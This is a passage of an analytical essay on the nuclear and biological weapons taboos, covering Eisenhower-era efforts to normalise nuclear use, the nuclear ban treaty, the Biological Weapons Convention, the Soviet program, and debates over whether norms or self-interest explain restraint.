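The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear testing in 1958, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the treaty left them free to test underground and did little to slow the growth of their arsenals. Tannenwald values the treaty because governments had never before banned the testing of a weapon, and by doing so they confirmed that nuclear weapons were special.

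Most of the protesters wanted disarmament, and by that standard they failed. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a 2010 interview in SGI Quarterly, Tannenwald said there was no significant disarmament until the Cold War ended. She thinks the movement's greatest achievement was that people could no longer think of a nuclear weapon as just another weapon.

### How Eisenhower and Dulles fought the taboo

Eisenhower took office in 1953 and wanted to rely on nuclear weapons because they cost less than large armies. That spring the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" attached to them. In October John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the administration had to find some way to "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". The administration adopted a policy that treated nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. In December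 1954 NATO authorized its commanders to plan on using them promptly against a Soviet attack, even if the Soviet Union had not used any.

Small nuclear weapons were central to the effort to have nuclear weapons treated like conventional ones. A hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, which was hard to justify as proportionate force, but a weapon for use against troops might seem acceptable. From 1953 until about 1958, Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. He compared atomic weapons with the Allied bombing of Germany. In 1957 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that newer weapons could confine most of their blast and radiation to chosen targets.

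Tannenwald finds overwhelming evidence that Dulles was trying to overcome revulsion at nuclear weapons at home and among the allies, though he may also have wanted to make the threat to use them more believable to Moscow. His private remarks support her finding. In a 1957 meeting about public objections to using nuclear weapons in local wars, he said that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought such weapons wrong for deeply religious reasons, and that the United States could not ignore opinion of this kind.

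By the end of the decade the campaign had failed. Dulles admitted in May 1957 that the world was not ready to accept nuclear weapons in local conflicts, and said that using them would make the United States look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". The following year Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation. When advisers reported enthusiastically on new hydrogen bombs, he replied that world opinion was more powerful.

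Neither Eisenhower nor Dulles had come to share the taboo, and Dulles still expected opinion to change. They gave way because they thought using nuclear weapons would be too politically damaging. A taboo can therefore constrain a leader who privately thinks it foolish, as long as enough other people believe in it. But the administration only partly gave way. When Eisenhower left office, officials were still arguing over whether to plan on treating nuclear weapons as conventional, and thousands of the weapons remained in the arsenal.

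### When non-use became a rule

Meanwhile the United States did not use the bomb in the Korean War, in 1954 to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, or in the confrontations with China over the Taiwan Strait. The reasons included a shortage of bombs, fear of retaliation, moral doubts and chance. Tannenwald argues that these reasons mattered less over time, as people came to expect non-use and then to think that governments owed it to others. After Korea, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already worried that the precedent they had helped to set would endanger their plans.

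The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers. By then each could destroy the other, and their leaders increasingly accepted that nuclear weapons were for deterring an attack. Tannenwald argues that this mutual fear does not fully explain why the weapons came to be seen as unusable, because the stalemate arrived only in the 1960s, after Dulles had already complained of a taboo.

Under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, some senior officials themselves believed that using nuclear weapons was wrong. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later wrote that a nuclear attack would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain for generations to come". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, shared his objections. Both men quietly let it be known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, although NATO's official policy depended on threatening to do so. Richard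 Nixon, by contrast, still talked to his adviser Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but Tannenwald thinks both men knew that other people's beliefs ruled it out.

Governments also began writing the expectation into law. In 1967 the United States joined an agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, accepting its first legal limit on where it could use nuclear weapons. In 1978 it promised, along with other nuclear powers, not to use them against countries that had renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The law never became a complete ban. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but it could not decide whether that held for a state whose survival was at stake.

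Two disputes in the 1970s show how firmly people had come to defend the line between nuclear and conventional explosives. In 1974 the American government gave up on engineers' proposals to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, partly because of cost and pollution, and partly because arms control officials did not want the world to get used to nuclear explosions. A few years later President Jimmy Carter's administration considered a neutron bomb, a small warhead with less blast and more radiation. In principle it suited the traditional rules of just war better than the huge warheads already in service. Protesters opposed it because it seemed more usable, and Carter shelved it.

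Americans' approval of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also fell, to slightly more than half by 1994, though Tannenwald acknowledges that a decline in anti-Japanese racism may explain some of the change.

How far the taboo spread beyond the United States is less clear. Israeli leaders were reluctant to consider nuclear weapons in the wars of 1967 and 1973, and the historian Avner Cohen attributes this partly to moral inhibition. The Soviet Union fought for years in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, though its archives may yet show that it had reasons other than the taboo. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and then promised not to use them first, but qualified the promise in 2003 to allow a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack. Pakistan, which has the weaker army, declined to make the same promise.

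### From using the bomb to owning it

The taboo on use left many nuclear weapons in place and may even have made them easier to accept. Tannenwald argues that it stabilized deterrence, because each side could keep an arsenal without expecting the other to attack. Opponents of the bomb therefore had reason to challenge possession as well as use. In her 2010 interview, Tannenwald expected slow progress, with nuclear states pledging no first use and later accepting a legal ban on any use. Campaigners and non-nuclear governments moved faster and wrote a complete ban without the nuclear states.

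At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, governments and relief agencies shifted the debate to what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could treat the survivors. They concluded that no state or international body could cope adequately. This approach, known as the humanitarian initiative, gave doctors and survivors as much standing as strategists, much as the earlier campaign against land mines had done. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that grew out of a physicians' organization, pressed governments to respond with a legal ban.

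In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021 (Kawasaki, 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). By late November 2026 it had 75 full members and 26 further signatories, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026). Democracy Now! reported that the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the treaty's first review conference that week, as did the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. The absence of the allies without nuclear weapons matters because they could join without dismantling any, though they would have to give up that protection.

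On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they would never join it. They said it was incompatible with the nuclear deterrence they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the review conference, took the opposing view that it "defies credibility" to suppose that governments can keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

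Experience can't settle the matter for either side, because successful deterrence or good luck could explain a long peace. The consequences of being wrong are very serious under either policy. But the critics have a strong point about the treaty's direct effects, because it binds only countries that had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty have kept trying to discredit deterrence itself. Their declaration of December 4, 2026 attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, told the conference that nobody can responsibly manage "a genocidal capability". The members also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according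 to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian whose father, Yami Lester, was blinded by British tests in South Australia in 1953, was among those asking for recognition.

Campaigners also hoped that a ban would make banks and pension funds uneasy about the companies that build nuclear weapons. Some investors evidently do regard these weapons as shameful. In January 2018, six months after the vote on the treaty, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in such companies. But Norway's state oil fund, one of the largest investors, had excluded Boeing and several other firms on the same grounds in 2006, long before the treaty existed.

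### The norm in 2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences they have never seen". MacDonald, writing that March, thought such threats weaken the taboo without breaking it, because they lead people to see nuclear use as one more option. She was somewhat reassured that the United States did not raise its nuclear alert level and that it postponed a missile test that might have looked provocative.

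Analysts disagree about how much the threats have weakened the taboo. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, concludes that explicit threats by world leaders are quickly weakening it. *House of Cards?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, more cautiously finds that governments still broadly support the norms against using, testing and spreading nuclear weapons, but contest them more than before. The main risk it identifies is that the failure of one norm could cause the others to fail.

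The norm against testing is under the most visible pressure. Russia has withdrawn its ratification of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. In autumn 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does the testing, that it already tests weapons in many ways without nuclear explosions, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify what Trump meant. The specialists Losey (2025) consulted for *Experts* agreed that if the United States carried out a full test, other countries would follow and gain knowledge they now lack.

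On September 30, 2026, the United States set off an underground blast in Nevada, but NNSA (2026), the federal agency responsible for the warheads, described it as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of small nuclear ones. Trevithick (2026) reported that the aim was to detect the kind of test that China is alleged to be conducting in secret. If the allegation is true, the secrecy suggests that China still expects an open test to harm its interests. Governments that use gas and deny it similarly disregard the taboo but fear the consequences of breaking it openly.

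New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits on their long-range arsenals for the first time since 1972. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects that number to grow. These are serious losses, but they are not direct evidence about the taboo on use, which took shape in the 1950s, when there were no limits at all. Woolf suggests that nuclear states could start repairing the damage by repeating their earlier statements about the dangers of nuclear competition. Such statements might not reassure anyone, because they require little of the states that make them.

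A revival of small nuclear weapons would threaten the taboo more directly. Tannenwald warned in 2005 that new "mini-nukes" would be especially damaging because they blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. Donlevy (2026) writes in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* that the United States now appears to be returning to such weapons for the first time since President George H. W. Bush retired most of them. In *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026), an opinion piece reprinted by nuclear-news, the arms control advocate Joe Cirincione compares a current Pentagon strategy review with the battlefield plans of the 1950s. Cirincione is a critic, and he is working from officials' hints. The Pentagon does not intend to publish the review, whereas Dulles had to make his case in public and lost.

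The other weak point is the president's sole authority over the weapons. Truman established it to keep them away from the generals, but it depends on the president's own restraint. During the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump showed many of the psychological traits that could lead a leader to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

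Nobody knows whether the nuclear taboo would survive being broken. The gas taboo has outlasted repeated violations, but Tannenwald thinks this one is more fragile, because any use would be public and there are few states to contain the damage. Much would depend on who broke it. If terrorists used a nuclear weapon, governments could treat the attack as an outrage and tighten the rules. A deliberate strike by the United States or another major power would be much harder to dismiss, particularly if it seemed to work.

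## What did the taboo on biological weapons prevent, and what did it miss?

The taboo on biological weapons has held up much better against use than against possession. The only large-scale use on record is Japan's, against the Chinese during the Second World War. But Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries with organized programs since the start of the twentieth century. The number of simultaneous programs peaked at ten in the late 1970s, shortly after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

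The gas taboo drew on memories of the Western Front, and the nuclear taboo drew on Hiroshima and fallout. The West had no comparable memory of germ warfare, and Western governments knew little about the Japanese program while it was running, so the revulsion toward biological weapons must have had other sources.

### Disease, poison and treachery

In *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Bentley (2023) begins with how disease harms people. An infection is invisible and works inside the body, so its victim cannot run from it as they might from a gunman. Some infections also spread from person to person, so an attacker can't choose who falls ill. Bentley concedes that this last objection doesn't fit every biological weapon and isn't unique to them, because anthrax is not contagious and land mines also kill indiscriminately.

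Other scholars look for the taboo's origins in attitudes to poison. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, studied imagery in Western literature and in campaigns against contaminated food and pollution, and concluded that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on an older taboo against poison. Military manuals treated poisoning as the conduct of a criminal, not a soldier, because a poisoner acts treacherously and out of sight. Cole (2016), in *The Poison Weapons Taboo*, considers still older origins, including attitudes to snakes and the close links many societies made between medicine, poison and mysticism.

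Ancient feelings of disgust can't explain much of the taboo by themselves. McCauley and Payne (2010), in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, recount that armies threw infected corpses into enemy camps long before anyone understood germs. France began a biological weapons program in 1921, Japan in 1929 and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Price found that inborn horror doesn't fully explain the gas taboo, and it doesn't fully explain this one either. Diplomats and campaigners can appeal to disgust, but someone still has to turn it into a rule.

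The first rule against biological weapons came about because the public associated them with gas. The Geneva Protocol covered both in 1925, when biologists were well behind chemists in making weapons.

In her chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, Bentley describes how disgust becomes policy. People disgusted by a weapon come to treat it, and any government that wants it, as abnormal. They also come to see it as an exceptional danger that deserves attention ahead of other weapons, which she calls fetishization. The two attitudes strengthen each other, and governments then write both into law. The preamble of the Biological Weapons Convention calls germ warfare "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and James Leonard, an American ambassador to the United Nations, said his government negotiated the treaty to "get a norm" against it "on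 the books".

Leonard's remark is good evidence that American diplomats wanted a norm, but weaker evidence that they wanted it out of disgust, because a government may also want a norm that suits its interests.

### How well the weapons worked

The rival explanation is that governments gave up germ weapons because the weapons were unreliable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs, makes the technical case for this explanation in the same collection as Bentley. Bacteria and viruses mutate, and they react to every change in how people handle them. Scientists learn to manage this through years of practice, and they can't write down much of what they learn.

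The American biological weapons program recruited researchers from leading universities, but none of them had made such weapons before. Veterans of the program thought it had taken them about twenty years to learn how to work with the agents. Contamination spoiled batches as production grew, and botulinum toxin stopped being toxic when the scientists turned it into a spray. After 27 years and an estimated $700 million, the United States had a small arsenal of bombs and no missile that could deliver germs.

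Failure doesn't explain why the American biological weapons program ended when it did. According to *Biological warfare*, a review of the program's history in Issues in Science and Technology, the program had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when President Richard Nixon closed it. The United States would have had more reason to abandon it as a failure in 1949.

Bentley goes further. Some analysts think germ weapons would be potent and easy to acquire, so their usefulness is at least in dispute, and she argues that uselessness therefore cannot explain why governments have not used them. Her conclusion is hasty, because leaders acted on what they believed at the time, and a germ bomb that works may still be a worse choice than another weapon in the arsenal. Britain, France and the United States all abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones.

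### Nixon's renunciation

Public anger about chemical weapons was a major cause of the American decision on biological weapons. Reports from Vietnam described US helicopters dropping tear gas on Vietcong strongholds and bombers immediately following with high explosives, which made it hard to defend the gas as humane. Accidents during the testing and transport of chemical weapons brought more bad publicity, and Congress held hearings on the chemical and biological programs together.

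Defense Secretary Melvin Laird himself requested an immediate review in 1969, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had also been pressing for a change.

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (November 25, 1969), Nixon said that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate. It would limit its research to defense and dispose of its stocks. His stated reason was that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

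Nixon treated chemical weapons differently, promising only that the United States would not use them first. The order that carried out his decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and refer separately to a chemical warfare program and a biological research program. Campaigners had benefited for years because the public confused gas with germs. Nixon separated the two so that he could give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones.

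His advisers also had strategic reasons. Henry Kissinger pointed out that unpredictable weapons were of little use for retaliation or deterrence and would be most valuable to whoever struck first. Officials also thought of germs as a poor country's weapon of mass destruction. McCauley and Payne put the cost of equipping a small anthrax laboratory at about $220,000, while a nuclear arsenal costs billions. A country that already had nuclear weapons therefore stood to gain if everyone gave up biological ones.

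These motives do not make the moral one irrelevant. Cross and Carus observe that governments readily agree to give up weapons of little use, especially when doing so wins them diplomatic credit. But a government wins that credit only if other people already dislike the weapon. Nixon's calculation therefore depended on the stigma, whether or not he shared it.

The United States did disarm, and Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970. Between May 1971 and May 1972, the Defense Department destroyed the germs it had stored at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, for use against people, including 220 pounds of dried anthrax bacteria and 804 pounds of dried tularemia bacteria. It also halved its annual budget for biological research to $10 million.

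### A ban on purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban the production of an entire category of weapon. Its drafters could not just ban dangerous organisms, because medical laboratories need them to make vaccines and diagnose disease, and a list of banned organisms would have missed any discovered or altered later.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs and toxins according to their purpose. A government may not make or keep them in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" here means for preventing disease. The article also forbids weapons and equipment designed to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

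Under this rule, a flask of anthrax bacteria is legal in a laboratory testing a vaccine and illegal in one preparing to fill a bomb. A visitor who found the flask would have to work out its owners' intent. The amount can be a clue, since a vaccine laboratory has little need for hundreds of pounds of dried bacteria. But Cross and Carus note that countries rarely stored germ weapons, and that the large programs tended to keep factories ready to make them when needed. Defensive research makes intent even harder to judge, because scientists may have to produce a germ to test whether a vaccine or mask protects against it.

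The nuclear taboo's line is between any nuclear weapon and none, and outsiders can often check whether it has been crossed. The line for biological weapons is just as absolute in law, but whether people have crossed it depends on what they intend to do.

The treaty has no inspectors, because governments thought effective inspection was impossible. A 1991 conference asked experts to study inspection methods, and from 1995 to 2001 diplomats negotiated a draft agreement to add inspections. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, argued that nobody could list all the relevant sites, because almost any serious biological laboratory could do weapons work and the United States alone had tens of thousands of facilities that might qualify. American officials also worried about drug companies' trade secrets and the security of their own defensive research.

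The draft did have weaknesses. The Stimson Center, a think tank, assembled specialists from industry and weapons inspection. They wanted inspections but thought the draft provided too few inspectors and too little time at each site. They proposed that inspectors compare buildings with their blueprints, talk to staff at their lab benches and, if something looked wrong, take samples from air filters and freezers.

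Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks even poor inspections would be worthwhile. A government that expects inspectors must stop its secret work or move it. Moving fragile organisms can destroy them, and the staff may lose some of their skill before they start again.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Convention, and Moscow was one of three cities where governments could sign it. But its biological weapons program grew after the signing. Much of the program operated inside Biopreparat, an organization that passed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines.

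Most countries' biological weapons programs have had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. The American program employed about 3,000 people at its height in 1969. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands and lasted more than six decades.

Other governments had some warning. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The program's real extent began to emerge in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* says American officials had long known about it. But according to Cross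 and Carus, US intelligence grossly underestimated its size, and a former director of the National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

The results were poor for the money. Soviet scientists made weapons from familiar diseases, but they failed to develop new engineered germs despite trying for the last twenty years of the program. They also never built a warhead that would protect germs when a ballistic missile re-entered the atmosphere.

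Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames secrecy for much of this. Managers of secret programs divide the work into small units and discourage people from talking to each other, so one team does not learn what another has found. At Vector, a laboratory told to mass-produce the Soviet smallpox weapon, experienced virologists could not do it until the weapon's original designers came from another site to train them, and even then it took five years.

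If she is right, the taboo failed to prevent the program but weakened it by making secrecy more necessary. The taboo was not the only reason for the secrecy, because Soviet military work was secret anyway and governments hid their biological weapons programs long before 1972.

The taboo seems to have had less effect on the scientists' consciences. Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's deputy director, recalled in his memoir that early in his career a security officer told him about the treaty and said the Americans had signed it too but were lying. Alibek believed him. A scientist who thinks the other side is cheating can accept that germ weapons are wrong and still make them because he believes he is defending his country. The treaty had no inspectors, so Alibek had no way to find out that the American program had ended.

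Iraq also signed the Convention in 1972 and hid a weapons program behind pharmaceutical research. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them in.

Bentley argues that the exposure of the Soviet program strengthened the taboo, because other governments condemned the program and the United States did not restart its own. Price reasoned the same way about Syria's use of gas. In both cases, condemnation may have discouraged imitators without stopping the offender. In April 2025 the US government stated that Russia still had an offensive program and that North Korea had one too.

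### Could the taboo help to start a war?

McCauley and Payne make a more unusual criticism. They argue that biological arms control has come to do the opposite of what arms control should do. They draw on the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that arms control should make war less likely, above all by limiting weapons that tempt a frightened opponent to attack first.

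Governments have strengthened the rule against using germ weapons, for example by withdrawing the reservations that let them retaliate in kind under the Geneva Protocol. But efforts to limit the ability to make the weapons stalled in 2001. Many countries therefore have laboratories that their rivals find suspicious and can't inspect. The more abhorrent people find germ warfare, the more they fear those laboratories. Threatening to retaliate is less reassuring than it is with nuclear weapons, because a germ attack is hard to trace. Leaders have to judge the danger by what they think of the other government, and they may strike first if they think badly enough of it.

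McCauley and Payne were writing a few years after the United States, with allied support, invaded Iraq, arguing that a hostile government might use weapons of mass destruction or give them to terrorists. The invaders found no biological arsenal. The war had several causes, and fear of biological weapons alone would probably not have started it, but it shows a government acting on suspicion where it lacked evidence. McCauley and Payne also accuse Washington of applying the rule against biological weapons selectively. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, acknowledged that the United States had chosen not to publicly name some countries with covert programs.

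They do not want to abandon the taboo. They want governments to add inspections to it, as they did with chemical weapons.

Bentley mentions the charge that the taboo is "potentially dangerous" but answers it only in general terms, pointing out that successive American strategies have treated norms as essential to preventing biological attacks. In her chapter, she defends the taboo more fully, arguing that blocking or deterring a biological weapons program leaves the desire for one in place, while a strong enough taboo would remove that desire: "Strategic restraint is firefighting; the taboo puts out the fire." She admits that this is a thought experiment and does not propose abandoning the other measures.

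A government cannot observe whether its rival has stopped wanting biological weapons. Bentley also wants policymakers to encourage the feeling that germ warfare is exceptionally evil, the same feeling that McCauley and Payne expect to make leaders reckless. Stronger revulsion is safer when governments can check on each other, and the two sides have little to disagree about on inspections themselves.

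A taboo might also stop officials from thinking about a threat at all, leaving their country unprepared. Nixon's recollections offer some support for this. He had attended the National Security Council for eight years as Eisenhower's vice president, and he recalled that assessments of American and foreign capabilities in this field "were really considered taboo". He may only have meant that the subject was highly secret. Either way, the laboratories kept expanding, but because of the silence no president thoroughly examined their purpose until 1969. Since then the United States has built a very large defensive research program, so revulsion at the weapons has evidently not prevented it from preparing to defend against them.

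### Why governments have rarely used them

Cross and Carus make the most direct recent case against the taboo as the main explanation for governments' restraint. They accept that germ weapons carry an unusual stigma, but think the weapons' limited usefulness "almost certainly outweighs" it. Norms against the weapons have arguably come under more strain in recent years. If those norms had been holding governments back, one would expect more state programs by now, but the number has not risen.

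That inference depends on an accurate count. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies are largely incapable of detecting small covert programs, and the agencies missed most of the largest program in history. Past programs are hard to count too. One study cited in Bertherat and colleagues' collection found that 44 countries had been suspected of having a program since 1915, of which 23 had or probably had one and 18 never did. Today's low count may be correct, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence about causes.

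Usefulness and stigma are also harder to separate than this debate suggests. A weapon deters only if others know about it, and Cross and Carus point out that no government could now announce a germ arsenal because the Convention and its norms are so widely accepted. For the same reason, a germ arsenal brings no prestige. The taboo has thus removed deterrence and prestige, two of the main benefits that governments get from nuclear weapons, which explains some of the uselessness that Cross and Carus describe.

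The purely technical part of the explanation could also weaken. Lentzos (2016) warned in *Biology's Misuse Potential* that advances in bioscience were significantly eroding the barriers to acquiring and using biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to such claims by arguing that new techniques bring new difficulties, which people again need practice to overcome. If Lentzos is closer to the truth, prevention will have to depend more on the taboo than it has so far.

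Supporters of both explanations can point to COVID-19. Bentley thinks the pandemic deepened the taboo by showing people what a germ attack might look like. Cross and Carus think it reminded governments that nobody can control a contagious disease once it spreads. Some skeptics fear that it also showed potential attackers, including terrorist groups that do not share the taboo, how vulnerable societies are.

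Cross and Carus expect any future use of biological weapons by governments to be small and secret, such as assassinations, sabotage, or attacks on an enemy's crops and livestock. Rhodesia and South Africa set precedents by using biological agents against guerrillas, and such attacks have usually gone undetected at the time. A taboo does little to restrain a government that expects nobody to notice its attack, because that government doesn't expect to have to explain it.

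## Do weapons taboos restrain anyone, or do fear and self-interest explain the restraint?

Governments that had gas or nuclear weapons have usually fought their wars without them. Scholars offer four explanations. Deterrence theorists say leaders feared that the enemy would retaliate with the same weapons. Others say the weapons were seldom worth using, since gas drifts with the wind and a nuclear bomb may ruin the territory an army is trying to take. The political scientist T. V. Paul argues in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that prudent leaders worried about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent for others, and that repeated restraint grew into a tradition. He prefers that word to "taboo" because nuclear states have gone on planning to use the weapons. The fourth explanation is moral prohibition, and Price and Tannenwald think the other three are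 incomplete without it.

All four explanations predict that two nuclear-armed rivals will avoid nuclear war, so the long peace between the superpowers doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ when the enemy cannot retaliate and the weapon would help. If fear or low usefulness explains restraint, a government in that position should use the weapon. If Paul is right, it should usually hold back but use the weapon when the stakes are high enough, and its officials should talk about precedent and reputation. If a moral prohibition explains restraint, the government should hold back even if that means heavy losses, and its officials should call using the weapon wrong or never bring it up. Restraint in such a case is therefore evidence against fear and low usefulness, but telling a tradition from a taboo also requires knowing what officials were thinking.

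### When the enemy could not easily hit back

Late in the Second World War, American troops in the Pacific fought Japanese soldiers dug into tunnels and caves. Price and Tannenwald judge that gas would have been enormously effective there, and that the United States faced no threat of retaliation. The second claim is too strong, because Japan had gas and had used it in China. American commanders had to allow for gas attacks on their troops, though not on American cities.

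Neither the low usefulness of gas nor a general concern for human life explains this case well. The US government did not use gas on Japanese soldiers, but it burned Tokyo and dropped two atomic bombs, killing civilians, so its restraint was specific to gas.

Historians usually give three reasons why armies did not use gas in the Second World War: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were unprepared to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the lack of preparation resulted partly from the abhorrence, which had kept gas from becoming standard equipment. They also ask why leaders dreaded retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs or submarines, since fear of retaliation did not stop anyone from using those weapons.

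The American decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea is harder to interpret. The United States had a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union, and neither North Korea nor China had any nuclear weapons, but a shortage of bombs, doubts about their effect and worry about a wider war all favored restraint. The records of policy discussions are more helpful than the decision itself. In the spring of 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles seemed more concerned about the political damage from defying public opinion than about any material obstacle.

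Price and Tannenwald find a hint of something closer to a moral argument in 1958, when China was shelling Quemoy and Matsu, Taiwanese-held islands just off the Chinese coast. State Department officials who thought Dulles too eager for a nuclear strike estimated how many civilians it would kill on the islands. The estimates may have made him less eager, but the evidence for this is weak.

During the Vietnam War, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and small ones might have been useful against bridges and dams. It used none and eventually lost the war. We would expect this restraint if a strong taboo were at work, but fear of escalation could also explain it, since North Vietnam had two nuclear-armed allies by the mid-1960s.

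Skeptics add that the United States has not had a vital interest at stake in any war since 1945, so there has been no hard test of the taboo. Price and Tannenwald reply that American leaders in the 1950s considered using nuclear weapons over less than vital interests, while people now assume that only the direst emergency could justify it. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't show that the new attitude would survive a desperate war. A rule that holds only while the stakes are modest may be no more than the tradition Paul describes.

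The 1991 war against Iraq is the clearest test of whether deterrence explains nuclear restraint. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power was likely to fight for it. Its troops were massed in the desert, where a small nuclear weapon could have been effective. American officials all but ruled out using nuclear weapons, and an official reportedly explained, "We just don't do things like that."

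But the American-led coalition hardly needed nuclear weapons. Officials said conventional weapons could do equivalent damage without the moral "downside". Near the end of the war, the coalition used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear explosion. Since the coalition gave up so little by not using nuclear weapons, their low usefulness could still explain its restraint.

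Price and Tannenwald respond that the United States had better conventional weapons partly because of the taboo. In the 1950s it relied on nuclear weapons to save money on conventional forces. Later it spent heavily on precise conventional weapons that a president could use. If they are right, the taboo had much of its effect years before the war, when officials decided what to buy. Those purchases did not necessarily spare civilians. The coalition wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many people then died of disease and lack of clean water, food and medical care.

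| Case | Could the enemy retaliate in kind? | Would the weapon have helped? | What the case counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas against Japan | On the battlefield | Yes, against troops in caves | Low usefulness |
| Nuclear weapons in Korea | Only through the Soviet Union | Disputed | Nothing, without the documents |
| Nuclear weapons in Vietnam | Only through the Soviet Union or China | For some targets | Low usefulness, in part |
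| Nuclear weapons in Iraq, 1991 | No | Yes, but conventional weapons were enough | Fear of retaliation |

None of these wars combined an enemy that could not retaliate with a pressing need for the weapon. Each war therefore weakens at most one of the two self-interested explanations, and a skeptic can still explain the Pacific by fear and Iraq by low usefulness. But this requires a different explanation for each war, while a stigma that made both weapons politically damaging to use would account for all of them.

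### When governments did use gas

The best evidence that fear explains the restraint comes from governments that broke the rule against gas selectively. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s but did not use gas against Britain a few years later. Japan used gas in China but avoided using it on a large scale against American forces, which could have replied in kind. Iraq gassed Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s but did not gas the coalition in 1991, which had far more powerful weapons. The Geneva Protocol condemned gas in all of these wars, but the enemies differed in their ability to punish its use.

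Price attributes the Italian and Iraqi attacks instead to the belief that the rules of civilized warfare did not fully apply outside the industrialized world. But the countries that outsiders regarded as uncivilized mostly had little gas, so both explanations predict nearly the same victims. The selective attacks do show that abhorrence alone did not restrain these governments.

Price and Tannenwald object to treating norms as separate from the other causes of restraint. They argue that public opinion constrains a president only if the public already disapproves of the weapon, and that people feared gas more than other weapons partly because of its stigma. They are probably right that the causes are entangled, but their argument can become hard to disprove if scholars attribute fear, poor preparation and low usefulness to the taboo as well. A fair test would change only one factor. Wars seldom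 allow that, so political scientists have turned to experiments.

### What people choose in a survey

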